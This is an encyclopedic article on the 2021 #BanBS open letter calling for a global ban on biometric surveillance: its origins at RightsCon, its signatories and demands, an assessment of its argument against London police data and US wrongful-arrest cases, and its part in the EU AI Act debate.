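# The 2021 global call to ban biometric surveillance, released at RightsCon

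## How the letter came about and who signed it, 2019 to 2021

The global call to ban biometric surveillance is an open letter dated 7 June 2021. In it, human rights, digital rights and consumer organisations asked governments to outlaw facial recognition and similar technologies where they enable mass surveillance, or discriminatory surveillance of particular groups, in places open to the public. Six organisations drafted the letter. More than 175 organisations and experts had signed it by the day it appeared, the opening day of RightsCon, an annual summit on human rights and technology. The coalition and campaign around the letter are called #BanBS, short for "Ban Biometric Surveillance".

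### How the technology works

Biometric systems use traits of a person's body or behaviour, such as the face, voice or gait. In a facial recognition system, software finds the face in a camera image, and a neural network (a program that has learned from many example photographs) converts it into a template, a long list of numbers. Training adjusts the network to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people. The system then compares the new template with those in a database and computes a similarity score for each pair.

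Two photographs of the same person almost never produce the same template, because light, angle and age change the picture. So somebody has to choose a threshold, and any similarity score above it counts as a match. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more people who are in the database.

The number of wrong matches also grows with the size of the database. British police search a national collection of more than 19 million custody photographs, as Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. If a system wrongly matched one pair of strangers in a million (a made-up rate, for illustration), a single search of that collection would return about 19 wrong people. Police may still prefer more candidates. Wilding and Boffey found that forces had complained that a more accurate version of their system gave them fewer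 potential suspects, and had successfully lobbied to use one with a known bias against women, young people and ethnic minorities.

Biometric identification, or one-to-many matching, means searching a database to find out who someone is. Biometric authentication, or one-to-one matching, checks that a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's. Biometric categorisation infers a trait such as gender, ethnicity or age from a face or body, and can do so without identifying the person. The letter calls this classification and includes the inference of emotions, which EU law treats separately. Real-time identification matches faces live or almost live, as people walk past a camera, whereas post identification searches recorded footage or photographs afterwards, as the British police do with custody pictures. The letter is mainly about identification,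 in either form.

### From a moratorium to a ban

For years, the usual international demand was a moratorium, meaning a temporary halt while researchers gather evidence or lawmakers write rules. Civil society groups asked for one on facial recognition as early as 2009, in a declaration issued in Madrid. They asked again in Tirana, Albania, in October 2019, through The Public Voice, a coalition that brings civil society groups into debates on privacy policy. The coalition's *Declaration* (2019) opens by calling for a moratorium on the use of facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, but its operative clause urges countries only to suspend "further deployment". It also asks them to review existing systems, destroy unlawfully obtained data, research bias and other risks, and set legal and technical standards before deploying anything more, which assumes that deployment might resume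 once the rules exist.

Marc Rotenberg, then president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American research and advocacy group, presented the declaration to the annual meeting of the world's privacy commissioners. EPIC's *Civil Society Urges Global Moratorium on Facial Recognition* (2019) reports that more than 60 organisations supported it, along with experts in 30 countries. The number of organisations later grew to more than 110, according to a *Reason Magazine* article that EPIC excerpted in 2023.

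San Francisco had already adopted a ban in 2019, and Boston and Portland followed in 2020. But each ban applied to only one city and came from local politics.

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies withdrew or withheld facial recognition from police within a few days of each other. IBM told members of Congress that it no longer offered general purpose facial recognition or analysis software, as Meyer (2020) reported in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*. Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of Rekognition, its image analysis product. In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, the company said it hoped a year would give Congress time to pass suitable rules, and it exempted organisations that search for trafficking victims and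 missing children. Microsoft then promised not to sell the technology to US police departments until a national law "grounded in human rights" governed it.

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft gave up less than the headlines suggested. O'Brien (2020) pointed out in *Microsoft joins Amazon, IBM in pausing face scans for police* that none of the three was a major seller of facial recognition to police, and that Microsoft then had no US police department as a customer for it. Lesser-known firms such as NEC and Idemia dominated government contracts. Microsoft had also opposed the outright bans in San Francisco and other cities.

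Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021, according to Computer Weekly, but in January 2024 it emerged that a US Justice Department inventory listed the FBI as a user of Rekognition. The product can analyse images for things other than faces, so the listing alone does not establish that the FBI was matching faces. In 2023 IBM signed a $69.8 million contract with the British government for a biometrics platform that would offer facial recognition to immigration and law enforcement officials, as Liberty Investigates revealed in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*.

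The companies' announcements were useful to campaigners, however, and the next RightsCon was only weeks away. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, has run the summit since 2011. The summit brings together activists, companies, officials, academics and journalists, and groups often use it to start coalitions or publish joint demands. At the 2018 summit in Toronto, for example, Access Now and Amnesty International launched a declaration on equality and machine learning. The 2020 summit ran online from 27 to 31 July because of the pandemic.

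That year's programme included a closed "Solve My Problem" session on facial recognition, a format in which invited participants work on a single, defined problem. The problem was how to clarify what companies such as Microsoft and IBM had promised, and how to build on the momentum to restrict or regulate the technology worldwide. Access Now's *RightsCon Online Outcomes Report* (2020) records that participants doubted whether safeguards could fully repair the damage, and that they discussed whether moratoriums were enough or bans were necessary. Groups in Europe tended to work on national and global policy, while groups in the Global South worked on litigation and on limiting local authorities. The organisers left with a plan for a permanent, broader coalition that would include racial justice advocates.

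That plan became #BanBS. Access Now's *RightsCon 2021 Outcomes Report* (2021) traces the coalition to a Solve My Problem session at the 2020 summit, the only one of that year's three such sessions to deal with facial recognition. EFF (2020) advertised another RightsCon session that week that also aimed to connect national campaigns against facial recognition, but Access Now's account of the coalition's origin does not mention it.

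### The European campaign

Some groups in Europe had decided to seek a ban before that session met. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, published a paper called *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* in May 2020. Later that year a dozen human rights groups started Reclaim Your Face, a campaign that EDRi coordinates. According to Digital Watch's *European NGOs launch 'Reclaim Your Face' campaign against facial recognition*, the campaign asked authorities and companies to be open about their use of facial recognition and justify it, and called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance.

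Reclaim Your Face then opened a European Citizens' Initiative, the EU's official petition procedure. Organisers have a year to collect a million signatures from EU citizens and must reach minimum numbers in at least seven member states. If they succeed, the European Commission has to meet them and explain formally whether it will act, but it does not have to propose a law. By 1 April 2021 the initiative had just over 43,500 signatures.

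Three weeks before the European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act, EDRi and its allies wrote to Didier Reynders, the EU's Commissioner for Justice. They wanted the law to explicitly ban, without exceptions, "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted" uses of biometrics in publicly accessible spaces, which are places that an undetermined number of people may enter, such as streets, stations or shops, whoever owns them. They argued that existing law generally prohibited the processing of biometric data but had gaps. In their view, organisations were interpreting the consent exemption in the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, too broadly. Police could process such data where "strictly necessary", but EDRi and its allies thought national authorities were applying that test badly.

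Sources disagree about how many signed. EDRi's headline gives 51 organisations, while the body of the letter gives 52. Statewatch, a British group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, reproduced the signatory list in *To protect fundamental rights, a ban on biometric mass surveillance is needed* (2021). That copy contains 52 organisations and three individuals, or 55 names. Biometric Update's *European privacy advocates urge biometric surveillance prohibition as EC considers AI legislation* gives 56 organisations, which is more than the list contains even with the individuals included.

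This European effort was separate from the global letter, but the two shared many participants. Of the 52 organisations that wrote to Reynders, 27 also appear on the later list of #BanBS signatories. EDRi said its part in the global coalition built on Reclaim Your Face, and it hoped worldwide support would answer EU policymakers who had dismissed the campaign's demands as unrealistic.

### The launch at RightsCon 2021

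The six drafters, according to Statewatch's copy of the *Open letter calling for a global ban on biometric recognition technologies* (2021), were:

- Access Now
- Amnesty International
- European Digital Rights (EDRi)
- Human Rights Watch
- the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group
- the Instituto Brasileiro de Defesa do Consumidor (Idec), a Brazilian consumer protection institute

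The letter names only these six, but Amnesty International later added a seventh, the free expression group Article 19, on the website of its own campaign against facial recognition. Access Now convened the coalition, and many other organisations commented on drafts. Amnesty International said the purpose was to help groups "to move from a moratorium towards a ban". The letter rejects a pause on the grounds that further study would only confirm the need for a ban.

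RightsCon 2021 ran online from 7 to 11 June, with 9,212 participants from 164 countries. The drafters had finished the letter before the summit began, and the participants did not debate or adopt it as a resolution. Access Now announced it on 7 June in a press release that did not mention the summit. Access Now made the connection afterwards, when it reported that 25 more civil society organisations and over 500 individuals had joined the coalition between the opening and closing ceremonies. The call can therefore fairly be described as "launched at RightsCon" if this refers to the timing and the campaign for signatures.

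### Who signed

The letter had 179 signatories from 55 countries at its launch, according to LRWC (2021), a Canadian lawyers' group that took the figures from the list itself. Most of the other published numbers are consistent with that total. Some groups gave round figures. Amnesty International wrote of more than 170 organisations, Access Now of over 175 organisations, activists and researchers, and Statewatch, in *The potential for abuse is too great*, of almost 180 organisations. Groups that gave an exact number usually left themselves out of it. ACHRS, a human rights group, counted itself and 178 others in its *Collective Call for Global Ban on Biometric Recognition Technologies* (2021), and EDRi wrote in its headline that it was joining 178. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, wrote in its *Open letter calling for a global ban on biometric recognition technologies*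 that it and its Swiss sister organisation were joining 177. Each of these counts comes to 179 once the groups themselves are included.

Sources differ on who the 179 signatories were. ACHRS called them all NGOs, while AlgorithmWatch's figure included individual experts. Another 25 organisations joined during the summit, bringing the total to 204. This is consistent with the "more than 200" organisations and experts given on the campaign's website, Access Now's *Ban Biometric Surveillance*. That total cannot include all of the roughly 500 individuals who also joined that week.

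The website's list of signatories, last updated on 21 December 2021, has 193 entries for organisations. It also names 29 individuals, followed by "and more". Data Privacy Brasil seems to be listed twice, once in Portuguese and once in English. Amnesty International, EDRi and ACHRS are missing, although all three publicly backed the letter.

Brazil has the most organisations, with 27 entries (26 without the apparent duplicate). The United States has 18 and India 16. Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom have seven each, Japan six, and France and Tunisia five each. Brazil and India are home to two of the drafters, which may partly explain their high counts. Support for the letter was much less European than support for the letter to Reynders. Some countries where the letter reports abuses, including China, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates, have no entry of their own.

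Digital rights groups make up a large part of the list, but many other kinds of organisations signed too. They include the industriAll European Trade Union, the European Public Service Union and two Indian disability organisations, Doctors with Disabilities and the National Platform for the Rights of the Disabled. The Rio de Janeiro branch of the Brazilian Bar Association, the Swiss Pirate Party and the Colombian Campaign to Ban Landmines also signed.

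The individual signatories include the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger, who both write about privacy, and the AI researchers Toby Walsh and Abeba Birhane, who was then a doctoral student. Joy Buolamwini, known for research on racial and gender bias in facial analysis software, signed as founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. According to Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group that signed both texts, the League had backed the 2019 moratorium, as had Access Now, Privacy International and the German group Digitalcourage. These groups had moved from supporting a pause to supporting a permanent ban in less than two years.

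## What the letter demands and whether its argument holds

The seven-page letter, which Statewatch hosts in full, calls for a ban on using facial recognition and remote biometric recognition for surveillance in publicly accessible spaces and in "spaces which people cannot avoid". Its examples include parks, schools, libraries, workplaces, transport hubs, stadiums, housing developments and social media platforms. The ban would apply to companies as well as governments, partly because companies can pass what they collect to the police.

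The letter mainly targets biometric identification, whether by face, gait, voice or some other trait. It covers authentication only where it also enables surveillance, for example where an operator builds a large central database that others could reuse. It also covers categorisation, and describes many systems for inferring gender or emotions as based on bad science. Anonymising the data or processing it inside the camera would not exempt an operator from the ban, since a camera can still single out a person in a crowd without identifying anyone by name. The letter does not distinguish between identifying people in real time and identifying them later.

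### What the drafters ask for, and from whom

The longest list of demands is for lawmakers. The drafters want them to:

- end public investment in these uses, and forbid government bodies to buy the technology for them
- prohibit governments and their contractors from using it for surveillance of publicly accessible spaces, with special emphasis on police, border and intelligence agencies
- prohibit private use in such spaces where it could enable mass or discriminatory surveillance
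- stop agencies from using results that companies have gathered with it, except for audits and compliance checks, and restrict their access to biometric data that companies store
- protect people against its use in decisions about housing, employment, social benefits and healthcare
- exclude its results as evidence for prosecuting or detaining people
- require disclosure to people who were subjected to it unknowingly, and provide reparation to those it harmed

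The letter calls on courts to prevent and redress the harm from biometric surveillance, and on data protection and consumer regulators to use their full powers, including by urging companies to stop using the technology. It asks the UN human rights office to condemn current uses of the technology to surveil communities. It calls on companies to stop making and selling the technology for mass or discriminatory surveillance, delete illegitimately acquired data and any models built on it, publish their government contracts, and not retaliate against employees who refuse to work on such systems. It also asks technology workers to organise against the technology, investors to press the companies they fund, and donors to pay for lawsuits and advocacy.

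The letter makes no exception for a missing child, a terrorist attack or a search that a judge has approved. Amazon's 2020 pause, by contrast, exempted organisations looking for missing children. The drafters would probably answer that the cameras needed to find one child would also scan everyone else, and would still be there afterwards. The letter sets no deadlines or penalties and leaves the legal means to each country, as long as the result is an outright ban.

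### How much the ban would cover

It is not obvious what the letter means by an "outright ban". Its opening sentence calls for a ban on uses "that enable mass surveillance and discriminatory targeted surveillance", which seems to allow uses that enable neither. But the letter soon adds, without that condition, that the technologies should "never be used in public or publicly accessible spaces". It defines discriminatory surveillance by its disproportionate impact on minorities, dissidents and other marginalised groups, but does not define mass surveillance.

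Campaigners have worded the demand both as a total ban on use in public spaces and as a conditional one. Access Now states on its campaign website that using these technologies in publicly accessible spaces enables mass and discriminatory surveillance, so the condition exempts no use in those spaces. EPIC (2021) summarised the demand without the condition, as a prohibition on government and private use in public spaces. But in its press release Access Now asked for a prohibition only "where such use could enable" such surveillance, and applied this condition to public bodies as well as private ones. In the letter itself, the condition qualifies only the ban on private use. A police force could accept the press release's version and argue that its own cameras fall outside the ban because they look only for listed suspects.

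The broad reading fits the letter better, because the letter also says that use in publicly accessible spaces must end "entirely". A legislator would still have to choose between readings, and the choice would matter in some ordinary cases.

The ban would not apply to unlocking a phone with one's face, even in a public place, because this is authentication and involves no surveillance. That would change if, for example, the phone's maker copied every owner's face template into a central database that others could search.

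The ban would cover a live camera that looks for wanted people at a railway station. The software has to analyse every passenger's face to find out who is on the watchlist, although police may call this targeted because the list contains only certain people. The letter also names transport hubs explicitly.

Recorded protest footage is a harder case. The letter's warning about people being "instantaneously identified" seems to refer to live systems. But the letter also objects to the criminalisation of protest, and its proposed prohibition specifically mentions criminal investigation, so it would almost certainly cover police who searched recordings to name everyone at a demonstration. It is less clear what should happen when a detective has one photograph of a murder suspect from a shop's camera. A single search is not mass surveillance in any ordinary sense, though the letter's rule on evidence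 would at least keep the result out of court.

### The case for a permanent ban

The drafters' reasoning can be put in five steps:

1. Developers and operators usually obtain people's biometric data without their knowledge or free consent.
2. If people in public can be identified instantly, or even think that they might be, they become less willing to protest, speak or meet.
3. Better accuracy would not help, because it would make the surveillance more effective.
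4. Safeguards and oversight cannot rule out abuse, and the harm always outweighs any benefit to public security.
5. A moratorium would therefore only delay a ban, since more study would lead to the same conclusion.

In step 1, the letter mistakenly describes "training data" as the databases against which a system compares new faces. The photographs used to train a network and the photographs that police search are usually separate collections. The objection about consent still holds, since people rarely agree to be in either. A bigger difficulty is that police do not normally need consent to hold a suspect's photograph or fingerprints. The objection is stronger for passers-by, whose faces the system processes even though nobody suspects them of anything.

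Step 2 is plausible, but the letter does not measure the effect. Polls in London do not measure it either. The Metropolitan Police cites support of 80 to 85% for its live cameras, while *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reports polling in which most Londoners had concerns about errors, racial bias, privacy or surveillance. Both findings could be right, because people can support something that worries them. To test the claim, researchers would have to find out whether people stay away from protests or other gatherings because of the cameras.

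Step 3 seems to me the best part of the argument once its implications are spelled out, though people with different fears may judge it differently.

Falling error rates do not answer the letter's main objection, because even a flawless system would let police identify everyone at a demonstration. But wrong matches alone cannot justify a permanent ban, since better software or better police work might prevent them.

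The argument depends mostly on step 4. The letter says that no safeguard could "fully eliminate" the threat, but few police powers could meet that standard. The argument also requires the harm to always outweigh the benefits, for every future system in every country. The letter supports this claim with examples of abuse but doesn't try to count the benefits. It also asserts that police already have enough people and technology to keep the public safe.

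Step 5 adds little. A moratorium wastes time if the earlier steps are right, but if they are in doubt, it would allow time to test them. The letter's practical concern, that a more dangerous surveillance infrastructure will become permanent, supports a temporary halt about as well as a ban.

### Live cameras in London

London's Metropolitan Police make the most detailed opposing case. In the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, Commissioner Mark Rowley argues that the technology catches dangerous people, rarely makes mistakes and operates under effective safeguards. Officers put up signs where they use the cameras, and a trained officer reviews each alert before anyone acts on it. According to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026), Rowley also said that policing "will fail" if it cannot use technology to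 keep pace with criminals.

The Metropolitan Police has published a good deal of data. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) covers the year to September 2025, and South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* gives figures for calendar 2025, so the two periods overlap. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) describes a six-month pilot in Croydon, in south London, with cameras on lampposts and other fixed structures. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports on a separate trial by the railway police.

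| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 | about 3,100 | 10 |
| Metropolitan Police, calendar 2025 | over 3.5 million | 1,010 | about 3,500 | 12 |
| Metropolitan Police, Croydon pilot | over 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 | not given |
| Railway police trial | over 500,000 | none directly from a match | – | 1 |

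False alerts are rare on these figures. If each of the 962 arrests followed a correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts that year were false. None of the ten false alerts led to an arrest. Officers did not stop four of the people, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Over a quarter of the arrests involved violence against women and girls. One person arrested at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival had been wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman, which counts against the letter's claim that police already have sufficient resources.

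These are operational counts with no comparison group, however, so they cannot show how many of the same people officers would have found by other means, how many wanted people the cameras missed, or whether crime fell. Costs are also hard to judge. The railway police spent £320,000 on their trial, but Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, complains that the Metropolitan Police has not been open about the true cost of its deployments, which makes its claims about value difficult to assess.

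The evidence on racial bias is mixed. The Metropolitan Police cites tests by the National Physical Laboratory, which found the system balanced across ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the force uses, typically 0.64 and never below 0.6. That result depends on a setting that police can change, and other British forces have already lobbied for settings or systems that return more candidates. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black.

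Ten cases are a small sample, but they provide some evidence. If half of the people who passed the cameras were Black, and the system was equally likely to flag anyone by mistake, eight or more of the ten would be Black about one time in 18. If less than half were Black, chance would be a weaker explanation. But a watchlist with many Black faces could produce the same pattern without any fault in the software, because false matches tend to be between people who look alike.

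This would hardly matter to the letter's argument, which defines discrimination by its impact. Even a perfectly balanced algorithm would not resolve the dispute over where the cameras go. The Metropolitan Police says it sends them to areas with more crime, but Garbett argues that this leaves some Londoners "overpoliced and under protected".

Some evidence also supports the letter's warning about function creep, the gradual spread of a tool to new purposes. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British civil liberties group, objected that most people the cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. One success the force cites is the case of a registered sex offender whom the cameras picked out so that officers could check whether he was obeying a court order. He was not, and he went to prison. Many people would approve of that use, but it is broader than looking for fugitives. After the Croydon pilot,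 the force planned to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

The court found that the Metropolitan Police's policy complies with human rights law and contains clear safeguards. This finding seriously challenges the claim that effective oversight is impossible, but it does not settle whether the law should allow the practice. Big Brother Watch wants the force to stop until Parliament has legislated.

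### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The best-documented harm to individuals comes from a different use of the technology. In the American cases, somebody typically takes a still image of an unknown suspect and searches a large database for similar faces. It is therefore hard to judge the risk of these searches from the low false alert rate of London's live cameras, or the risk of live cameras from the American arrests.

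*More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, by Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), lists 14 people, most of them Black, whom US police are publicly known to have wrongfully arrested after a false match. They explain that a search is designed to find lookalikes, so a wrong result can mislead the people who are supposed to check it. A witness who sees the lookalike next to random filler photographs tends to pick the lookalike, and at least seven of the arrests followed such line-ups. Police also missed obvious differences. One person they arrested was eight months pregnant, and another was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the person in the picture.

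By June 2026 the known total was 15, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). That month the ACLU sued on behalf of Robert Dillon, whom police had arrested over an attempt to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. The police relied on a face recognition match from grainy footage and a restaurant employee's choice from a photo line-up. They did not tell the court that another employee had called the suspect a regular, or that a search of licence plate records had not found Dillon's car nearby. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the match had a similarity score of 93%, which is not the probability that Dillon was the suspect.

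The Maryland case that *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) counts as a second ACLU suit consisted of letters to three police departments. The ACLU of Maryland sent them on behalf of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who spent six months in jail over bank frauds in a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a list, and an unknown member of the list ran the search that produced Williams's name. In its letter to one of the departments, the ACLU (2026) blamed both the incorrect result and the lack of adequate follow-up.

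*Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026) reports that the ACLU has also taken up the case of Jason Killinger, whom Reno police arrested after a casino's system matched his face. His case and Williams's both bear on the letter's demand that police not use matches made by private parties.

The 15 known cases do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches produced them or how many similar arrests have gone unreported. They show that written safeguards can fail. In Kentucky, a department's policy treated matches only as leads, but a lawsuit accuses one of its detectives of arresting Alain Vizcay Osorio based on a match alone. In Ohio, a detective removed every mention of facial recognition from a search warrant application, according to a brief by the ACLU and others in NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026).

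The remedies that the ACLU seeks for Williams are narrower than a ban. It wants police to stop relying on searches by outsiders and to stop making arrests based only on a match that a person has confirmed by eye. Detroit accepted a similar rule in a 2024 settlement, and Indiana has put one into law. The courts may be moving the same way. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the judge in Osorio's case refused to dismiss the suit and held that police may not arrest someone on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Such rules would probably prevent many wrongful arrests if police followed them. But they would not stop police from correctly identifying protesters, so the letter's drafters would not be satisfied with them.

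### The American moratorium bill

More than 20 US cities and other jurisdictions ban police use of facial recognition, but no federal law does. On 25 September 2026 five Democrats in Congress, including Representative Pramila Jayapal and Senator Edward Markey, reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) describes it as a ban on federal agencies' use of biometric surveillance. According to Mills, it would also make some federal grants to states conditional on matching bans. Jayapal and Markey introduced an earlier version in March 2023, announced in *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use* (Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office, 2023), but it did not become law.

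In February 2026, they and two other senators had proposed a narrower bill. It would bar the two main immigration enforcement agencies from acquiring or using facial recognition, require the deletion of data already collected, and let individuals seek civil penalties (Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office, 2026, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*).

The September bill is called a moratorium, but it comes close to what the letter's drafters want from governments. Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, explains that federal agencies would need explicit authorisation from Congress for a biometric system. The halt would therefore last until Congress acted, whereas a pause with an end date would lapse if lawmakers did nothing. The main difference from the letter is that its drafters would also forbid Congress to grant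 the authorisation.

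## The demand in the EU debate, June 2021 to June 2023

The EU was already working on rules for facial recognition when the global letter appeared. The European Commission had published its proposal for the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, less than seven weeks earlier, on 21 April 2021. The letter does not mention the proposal, although some of its drafters were lobbying for changes to it. In its own letter that month, Amnesty International (2021) complained that the proposal fell "far short" of what was needed to protect people from harmful AI.

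The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents national governments, each decide what changes they want and then must agree on a single text. They usually do this in closed talks with the Commission, called trilogues. Until they agree, neither side's position has legal force.

### What the Commission proposed

Article 5 of the proposal listed practices that the law would prohibit, including police use of real-time remote biometric identification (identification at a distance) in publicly accessible spaces. Kilian Gross, a Commission official, explained the article to national governments in September 2021. His slides, Gross (2021), *AI Act proposal*, give the example of police checking every face in a town square, live, against their own database.

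Police could still do this for three purposes:

- to search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack
- to find or prosecute suspects in crimes on the European Arrest Warrant list, if the maximum sentence in that country was at least three years

Each government could decide whether to allow any of these. A judge or an independent administrative body would have to approve each use beforehand or, in urgent cases, afterwards.

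The third exception is much wider than the other two because the arrest warrant list is long. EDRi complained in *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) that the exception would have let police put cameras on every street to look for people who smuggle exotic plants.

The prohibition also did not cover police searches of recorded footage, such as the search Gross cited for offenders after the G20 summit in Hamburg. It did not apply to private operators either. The Danish football club Brøndby IF, for example, matches faces live outside its stadium to keep out banned fans. The proposal classed both uses as "high-risk", so they could continue if the systems met requirements such as those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The ban sought in the global letter would have covered the stadium cameras and allowed none of the three exceptions.

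Many politicians had asked for limits before either text appeared. In January 2021 Parliament asked the Commission to assess a moratorium on facial recognition, according to Wahl's *EP Input on AI*. Statewatch records that 62 civil society organisations called for limits on AI that unduly restricts human rights, including biometric mass surveillance, and that 116 members of Parliament then wrote a letter strengthening the call. Just before the proposal, 40 members went further and demanded a ban on facial recognition and other biometrics in public spaces, as Biometric Update reported in *EU restricts law enforcement use of public biometrics with new AI rules*.

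Some governments were pushing in the opposite direction. Justice and interior ministers met on 7 and 8 June 2021, just as the global letter came out, and several suggested a separate law for AI in policing. The proposal failed because too few other governments supported it. *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement* (Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas, 2023) was co-written by someone who attended the meeting.

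### The data protection authorities and the United Nations

The most authoritative support for a ban came on 18 June 2021, eleven days after the global letter. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, responded to the proposal in *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (EDPB-EDPS, 2021). They called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features, such as faces, gait, voice and keystrokes, in publicly accessible spaces "in any context". They also sought to ban large-scale remote identification online, biometric categorisation by traits such as ethnicity or gender, and most inference of emotions.

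The two bodies objected that the Commission's draft defined real-time identification as identification without "a significant delay". They said it was unclear how long that was, and that a system can identify thousands of people in a few hours. They argued that searching recorded protest footage could also deter people from protesting, and that private security cameras threaten the same rights as police cameras. They added that there would almost always be enough suspects at large to justify leaving the cameras on.

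This is close to what the global letter demands, and the opinion is clearer on some points, since it explicitly covers recorded footage. But it does not mention the letter, and the letter is unlikely to have prompted it, because the Commission had requested the opinion on 22 April and the EDPS had criticised the proposal as soon as it came out. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas describe that criticism as a request for a moratorium, but the EDPS had already written in the title of the press release they cite that a ban "is necessary".

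The letter's signatories had asked the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) to condemn current uses of the technology. In a September 2021 report on AI and privacy, the office called only for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces. According to Digital Watch's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights calls for moratorium on AI systems*, the moratorium was to last at least until the authorities could show, among other things, that they complied with privacy and data protection standards. The office called for bans only on AI applications that could not be used in line with human rights law.

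The office had thus taken roughly the position of the 2019 moratorium declaration, which the letter's drafters had just abandoned. It had also begun its work well before they wrote to it, since OHCHR (2021) drew on an expert seminar held in May 2020. Biometric Update's *UN human rights office warns biometrics and digital ID among surveillance tools* reports that, a year after OHCHR (2021), the office again recommended a moratorium. If the drafters hoped to move the office to a ban, they had not succeeded by then.

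### Parliament's resolution of October 2021

On 6 October 2021 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on police use of AI by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. Campaigners celebrated it as a vote for a ban. *Civic voices heard* (2021), by ECNL, a European group that works on civil society law, listed facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces among the things Parliament wanted to ban.

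*Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (European Parliament, 2021) called for a permanent prohibition on recognising people in publicly accessible spaces by "other human features", such as gait or voice. It called only for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition to identify people, with an exception for identifying victims of crime. The moratorium would last until the technology met fundamental rights standards and produced unbiased results, the law contained strict safeguards, and there was evidence that police needed the technology.

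Four paragraphs later, however, the resolution calls on the Commission to ban any processing of biometric data for law enforcement, including facial images, "that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces". The two requests are consistent if the moratorium covers all police identification by face, including a search for one suspect, and the ban covers only mass surveillance. But the resolution does not define mass surveillance, so it has the same gap as the global letter.

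Some members of the European People's Party (EPP), the main centre-right group, tried to remove even this call for a ban on mass biometric surveillance. Parliament rejected their amendments the day before the final vote, as Agence Europe reported in *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence*.

### The letter from 53 organisations

On 10 May 2022, while members of Parliament were preparing amendments to the AI Act, 53 organisations asked them to turn the October resolution into binding law. Statewatch (2022) published their letter in full. It quotes the resolution's call for a ban but leaves out the moratorium. The signatories wanted the ban in Article 5 to cover private operators as well as police, and both recorded footage and live images, with no exceptions. They would still have allowed people to unlock phones with their faces or use passport gates. They also wanted to make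 clear that an operator could not escape the ban by posting a warning sign.

This letter contains the clearest reference to the global call in the EU debate. It told members that over 200 civil society organisations, "from Burundi to Taiwan", had signed a letter for a global ban, though the campaign's website also counted individual experts in that figure. It argued that the EU would be the first region to regulate AI comprehensively, so its decision would affect biometric surveillance everywhere.

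The global call was one of many arguments in the letter, which also cited Italy's moratorium on public facial recognition, the German coalition government's support for an EU-wide ban, and a bill that Portugal had dropped. ARTICLE 19, which signed the letter, published a shorter version that kept these three examples but left out the global call.

The letter's 53 signatories may be better evidence that the global coalition mattered. They included groups from Honduras, Peru, Ecuador, Egypt, Kazakhstan, Thailand and Japan, which had less obvious reasons to lobby the European Parliament. Almost all the groups that wrote to Commissioner Reynders in April 2021, by contrast, were European or international. The coalition could have helped recruit the groups from further afield, although the letter does not record how they came to sign.

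According to the same letter, the European Citizens' Initiative had over 70,000 signatures by May 2022, about 7% of the million it needed. In June 2023 EDRi put support for the whole Reclaim Your Face campaign at a quarter of a million people. Even if all of them had signed the initiative, it would have fallen far short, so the Commission never had to give it a formal answer.

### The vote of June 2023

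The Council had meanwhile moved further from a ban. A draft of November 2021 extended the purposes for which police could use live identification and let others use it on their behalf, according to Biometric Update's *Mass biometric surveillance in the EU private sector*. The common position that governments adopted in December 2022 also added crimes outside the arrest warrant list if national law punished them with at least five years in prison. EDRi reports that Austria and Germany openly disagreed with such wide use.

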